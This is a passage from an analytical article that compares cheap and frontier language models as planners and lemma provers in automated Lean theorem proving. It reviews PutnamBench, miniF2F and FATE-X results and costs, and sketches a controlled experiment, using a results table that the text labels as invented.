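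The formula also assumes that the planner has the same chance of success every time. If a theorem needs an idea that the cheap planner never finds, s is zero and more plans won't help. But a system that revises its plan can keep some of the finished lemmas, so a bad first plan wastes less than the formula suggests.

### Cheap models that plan for themselves

In Goedel-Architect, DeepSeek-V4-Flash does all the planning and proving. Most of its first blueprints did not lead to a proof, but revising them more than doubled the number of PutnamBench problems solved. So a cheap planner can make up for bad first plans if it gets useful feedback on them.

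Chung and colleagues then added informal proofs written by V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro, and allowed up to four attempts. The score rose from 75.6% to 88.8%. DeepSeek models may not have written all of these informal proofs. Ganguly and colleagues list Gemini 3.1 Pro as part of this setup, and Chung and colleagues used Gemini's proofs for four problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. If the total includes those four, removing them would lower the score only to 88.2%.

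An elaborate planning procedure may not be necessary. In the h1 harness, which leaves planning to the model, V4-Flash solved 598 problems without a blueprint or informal proofs from another system, one more than Goedel-Architect's best total with DeepSeek models. Moalla and colleagues estimate the cost at $1.08 per problem, compared with $1.47 for Goedel-Architect.

NEAR AI's system proved all 672 PutnamBench problems using DeepSeek V4. The agent keeps everything in one long conversation, so the same model plans and writes the proofs. Running the whole benchmark cost about $114 at DeepSeek's earlier prices, or about $329 at the prices Ganguly and colleagues used for EUREKA.

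That full score depended partly on repeated attempts at the hardest problems. It also comes from the leaderboard track that supplies the answers, so the planner has less to find.

EUREKA runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model that Ganguly and colleagues served themselves, so they could save its full reasoning text. In a mathematics run, 24% of turns in the first tenth used more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with under 2% in the last tenth. The median turn used about 390 tokens of reasoning a third of the way through and about 80 near the end. V4.1-Flash seems to do most of its planning early and then test small steps in Lean.

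This could help explain why restarting was so useful on olympiad problems. A fresh conversation may prompt the model to plan again with a partial proof to work from. Ganguly and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it.

### Hilbert with three different planners

No published experiment seems to change only the planner. The Hilbert paper (Varambally et al.) comes closest. It compares three general models as planners with the same lemma prover, the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2: Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. On miniF2F, it also tests the two Gemini models with a weaker lemma prover, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

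In Hilbert, the general model does all the planning and also writes short proofs of lemmas that the specialist fails to prove, so changing the general model affects part of the proving too.

| Planner | miniF2F with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | miniF2F with Goedel-Prover-V2 | Average tokens per solved problem, with Goedel-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 99.2% | 0.9 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 94.7% | 3.3 million |
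| GPT-OSS-120B | not tested | 90.8% | 0.1 million |

With Flash instead of Pro as the planner, the system solved 11 fewer of the 244 miniF2F problems with one prover and 4 fewer with the other. Changing the prover had a smaller effect, and Varambally and colleagues conclude that the choice of planner matters more. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. With Flash, the stronger prover solved five fewer problems than the weaker one, which suggests that differences of about five problems can arise by chance. miniF2F is also too easy to test planning well.

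With Goedel-Prover-V2, Flash used nearly four times as many tokens per solved problem as Pro. If both used a similar mix of input and output tokens, Flash would cost less per solved problem only if its price per token were below about 27% of Pro's.

PutnamBench produced a much larger gap between planners. The paper's main results list 88 solved problems with GPT-OSS-120B and 462 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with Goedel-Prover-V2 as the lemma prover. But the budgets were not equal. The Gemini result came from many retries per problem, without any record of the total computation. Varambally and colleagues later ran both versions with exactly one attempt per problem:

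| One attempt per problem | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 660 problems solved | 13.3% | 55.9% |
| Average tokens per solved problem | 2.0 million | 24.4 million |
| Median model calls per solved problem | 160.5 | 817 |
| Failed while writing the skeleton | 497 | 79 |
| Failed while fitting the lemmas into the proof | 68 | 81 |
| Failed while proving a lemma | 6 | 130 |

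As a planner, Gemini still solved about four times as many problems as GPT-OSS with equal attempts. Nearly all the failures with GPT-OSS came before lemma proving could affect the result. It seldom produced a usable plan, so a better lemma prover would have made little difference.

GPT-OSS's plans added little to what the specialist, Goedel-Prover-V2, could do alone. Goedel-Prover-V2 had already solved 86 of 644 PutnamBench problems when it could correct its own proofs and had 184 attempts at each problem. On miniF2F, it solved 92.2% of problems without a planner when allowed 8,192 attempts at each, slightly more than it solved with GPT-OSS's plans.

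Both models had the same number of attempts, but Gemini's successful runs used about 12 times as many tokens on average, partly because they included harder problems that only Gemini solved. Varambally and colleagues found that Gemini also solved more at the same compute budget, so a larger token allowance can't explain the whole gap. But they measured compute in calls and tokens, not money. If GPT-OSS is much cheaper per token, the same amount of money would have paid for many more attempts, which they suggest could solve a meaningful share of the failed problems.

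### Bad plans or bad Lean?

A Hilbert skeleton has to compile, so GPT-OSS can fail to produce one either because its mathematical plan is poor or because it writes a good plan in faulty Lean. The failure counts don't separate these causes, but there is reason to suspect faulty Lean. In tests by Klingner and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B used expressions of the wrong type and nonexistent names more often than any other model tested.

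Rögnvaldsson and colleagues' design avoids much of this problem. Their planner is GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, and it writes its lemmas in ordinary language. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for translation then produces several Lean versions of each lemma. The system discards versions that do not compile, and GPT-OSS-20B picks the best of the rest.

The experiment didn't include a stronger planner, so it can't show how much worse the small one is. The larger Goedel-Prover-V2 had also solved all the test problems without a planner, so the results show only that a very small planner can produce some workable plans.

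DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows how much a planner's results depend on the procedure. When it filled both roles in Hilbert, it solved less of miniF2F than GPT-OSS-120B did with the specialist lemma prover, but in Goedel-Architect it solved nearly every problem.

### The case for a frontier planner

Numina Fuse separates planning from proving more strictly than most systems. Its orchestrator runs on Claude Opus by default, and the software's permissions prevent it from writing proofs itself. It passes the work to specialists and to batches of up to eight provers, which run on a cheap model.

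Asher and colleagues chose cheap provers because of their 52-lemma experiment, but they never ran a similar experiment with a cheap orchestrator. Fuse therefore shows that one team found it practical to combine cheap provers with an expensive orchestrator, but not whether the orchestrator needed to be expensive.

Caution is sensible on a project like Kakeya, where other files may use a planner's definitions for months. But frontier models did both the planning and the proving in its last phase, so that phase provides little evidence about the value of frontier planning alone.

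The strongest current evidence against relying on cheap models comes from harder theorems, though it also changes the planner and the prover together. Moalla and colleagues ran several models in h1 with different spending limits:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 research conjectures with known solutions | 64, limit $4.89 | 73, limit $150 | 78 |
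| FATE-X, 100 advanced algebra problems | 43, limit $14.35 | 81, limit $113 | 90, limit $38 |

On the research conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 66 solutions with a spending limit just under $9, while V4-Flash reached 64 with a limit of $4.89. The gap between them may be small at similar spending.

On FATE-X, however, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many problems as V4-Flash, with a spending limit less than three times as high. A higher limit for V4-Flash would probably narrow the 47-problem gap but seems unlikely to close it, though Moalla and colleagues did not test this.

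Similar gaps appear elsewhere. AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent could solve a group of Erdős problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it solved none of them with either of two smaller Gemini models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did far worse than two stronger models on Vero's repositories. When given informal proofs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Goedel-Architect solved nine problems that it had failed to solve on its own. This is more direct evidence about planning, since only this comparison keeps the lemma prover fixed, but the informal proofs supply a finished mathematical argument as well as help with the plan. Together, these results suggest that cheap models struggle more as theorems require more original or better organized arguments.

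A mixed system does not always save much money. A later Goedel-Architect run combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and solved 642 PutnamBench problems at $5.80 each. In h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved the same number at $6.32 each. The mixed system was only about 8% cheaper, though the comparison is rough because the two harnesses differ.

### Familiar problems, different software and newer models

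Most of the evidence for cheap planners comes from old competition problems with published solutions, which the models may have memorized. PutnamBench scores may therefore measure how well a model formalizes a known plan more than how well it invents one.

The evidence from newer problems is less clear. Goedel-Architect solved three problems from the 2026 USAMO, each starting from an informal proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4-Flash might have solved some of them without that help, but the paper reports no such run. EUREKA proved five of the six 2026 IMO problems, while h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six. The gap is small for such hard problems, although one problem's history in EUREKA includes a run with the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

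Which of two models does better can depend on the software they run in. On the same 100 Putnam problems, the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase but better than Opus in h1 at the same budget. In earlier experiments with AxProverBase, stronger models gained more from the same loop, but this reversal shows that the finding does not hold for every loop.

The Hilbert comparison also uses models from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cheap models have since overtaken some frontier models of that year. V4-Flash in Goedel-Architect did much better on PutnamBench than Gemini 2.5 Pro in Hilbert, and EUREKA proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, compared with seven for Claude Opus 4.5 in h1. The harnesses differ and the newer models may have seen solutions, but the gains are large enough that Hilbert's result may not hold for the cheap models of late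 2026. The result is better evidence that poor planning can limit success than that today's cheap models can't plan.

### A test of planners and provers

A better experiment would try one cheap model and one frontier model, released at the same time, in both roles. It would run all four combinations on the same theorems, with the same total spending limit for each theorem.

The theorems should come from papers published after both models' training cutoffs. Their published proofs should use many lemmas, perhaps 20 or more, and some of the theorems should require new definitions. People would first check the Lean statements. The researchers would then remove any theorem that either lemma prover could prove without a plan, since it wouldn't test planning.

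The planner would write definitions, lemmas and dependencies, but no proofs. Fuse already enforces this kind of separation. Each lemma prover would receive one lemma and could not change the plan. Its proofs would also need a length limit, because a strong prover might otherwise make up for a bad plan by working out a new argument inside a single lemma.

An experiment could separate bad mathematics from bad Lean by having both planners write their lemmas in ordinary language and use the same translation model, as in Rögnvaldsson and colleagues' system. In half of the runs, the planners could also receive the paper's informal proof. If the cheap planner matched the other one only in those runs, its main weakness would be finding the argument. If it still did worse with the proof, its difficulty would be turning an argument into useful lemmas.

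Here is an invented result for 200 theorems:

| | Cheap lemma prover | Frontier lemma prover |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap planner | 80 solved | 88 solved |
| Frontier planner | 130 solved | 134 solved |

In this case, a frontier planner adds about 50 proofs and a frontier lemma prover adds at most 8, so most of the extra money should go on planning. If the frontier planner helped only when paired with the cheap prover, that would probably be because the frontier prover was fixing the cheap planner's mistakes.

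Spending should include the cost of failed plans, failed lemmas and the translation model. A cheap planner could then use its savings to try more plans, as it would in practice. The researchers should also compare the first plan from each planner, because a cheap model might cost less per proof even if its plans are worse. Trying to disprove every unproved lemma would show how many of those plans contained false statements.

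Two hundred theorems would be enough to detect a fairly large difference between two planners paired with the same prover. If 30 of the theorems were proved with one planner but not the other, the better planner would have to account for at least 21 of those 30 proofs for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Repeated runs would help separate a real difference from luck on individual theorems.

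With a limit of $20 per theorem, one run of all four combinations would cost at most $16,000, about a tenth of what Chung and colleagues estimate for a single run of Hilbert on PutnamBench. Supplying the informal proofs in a second set of runs would double the cost.
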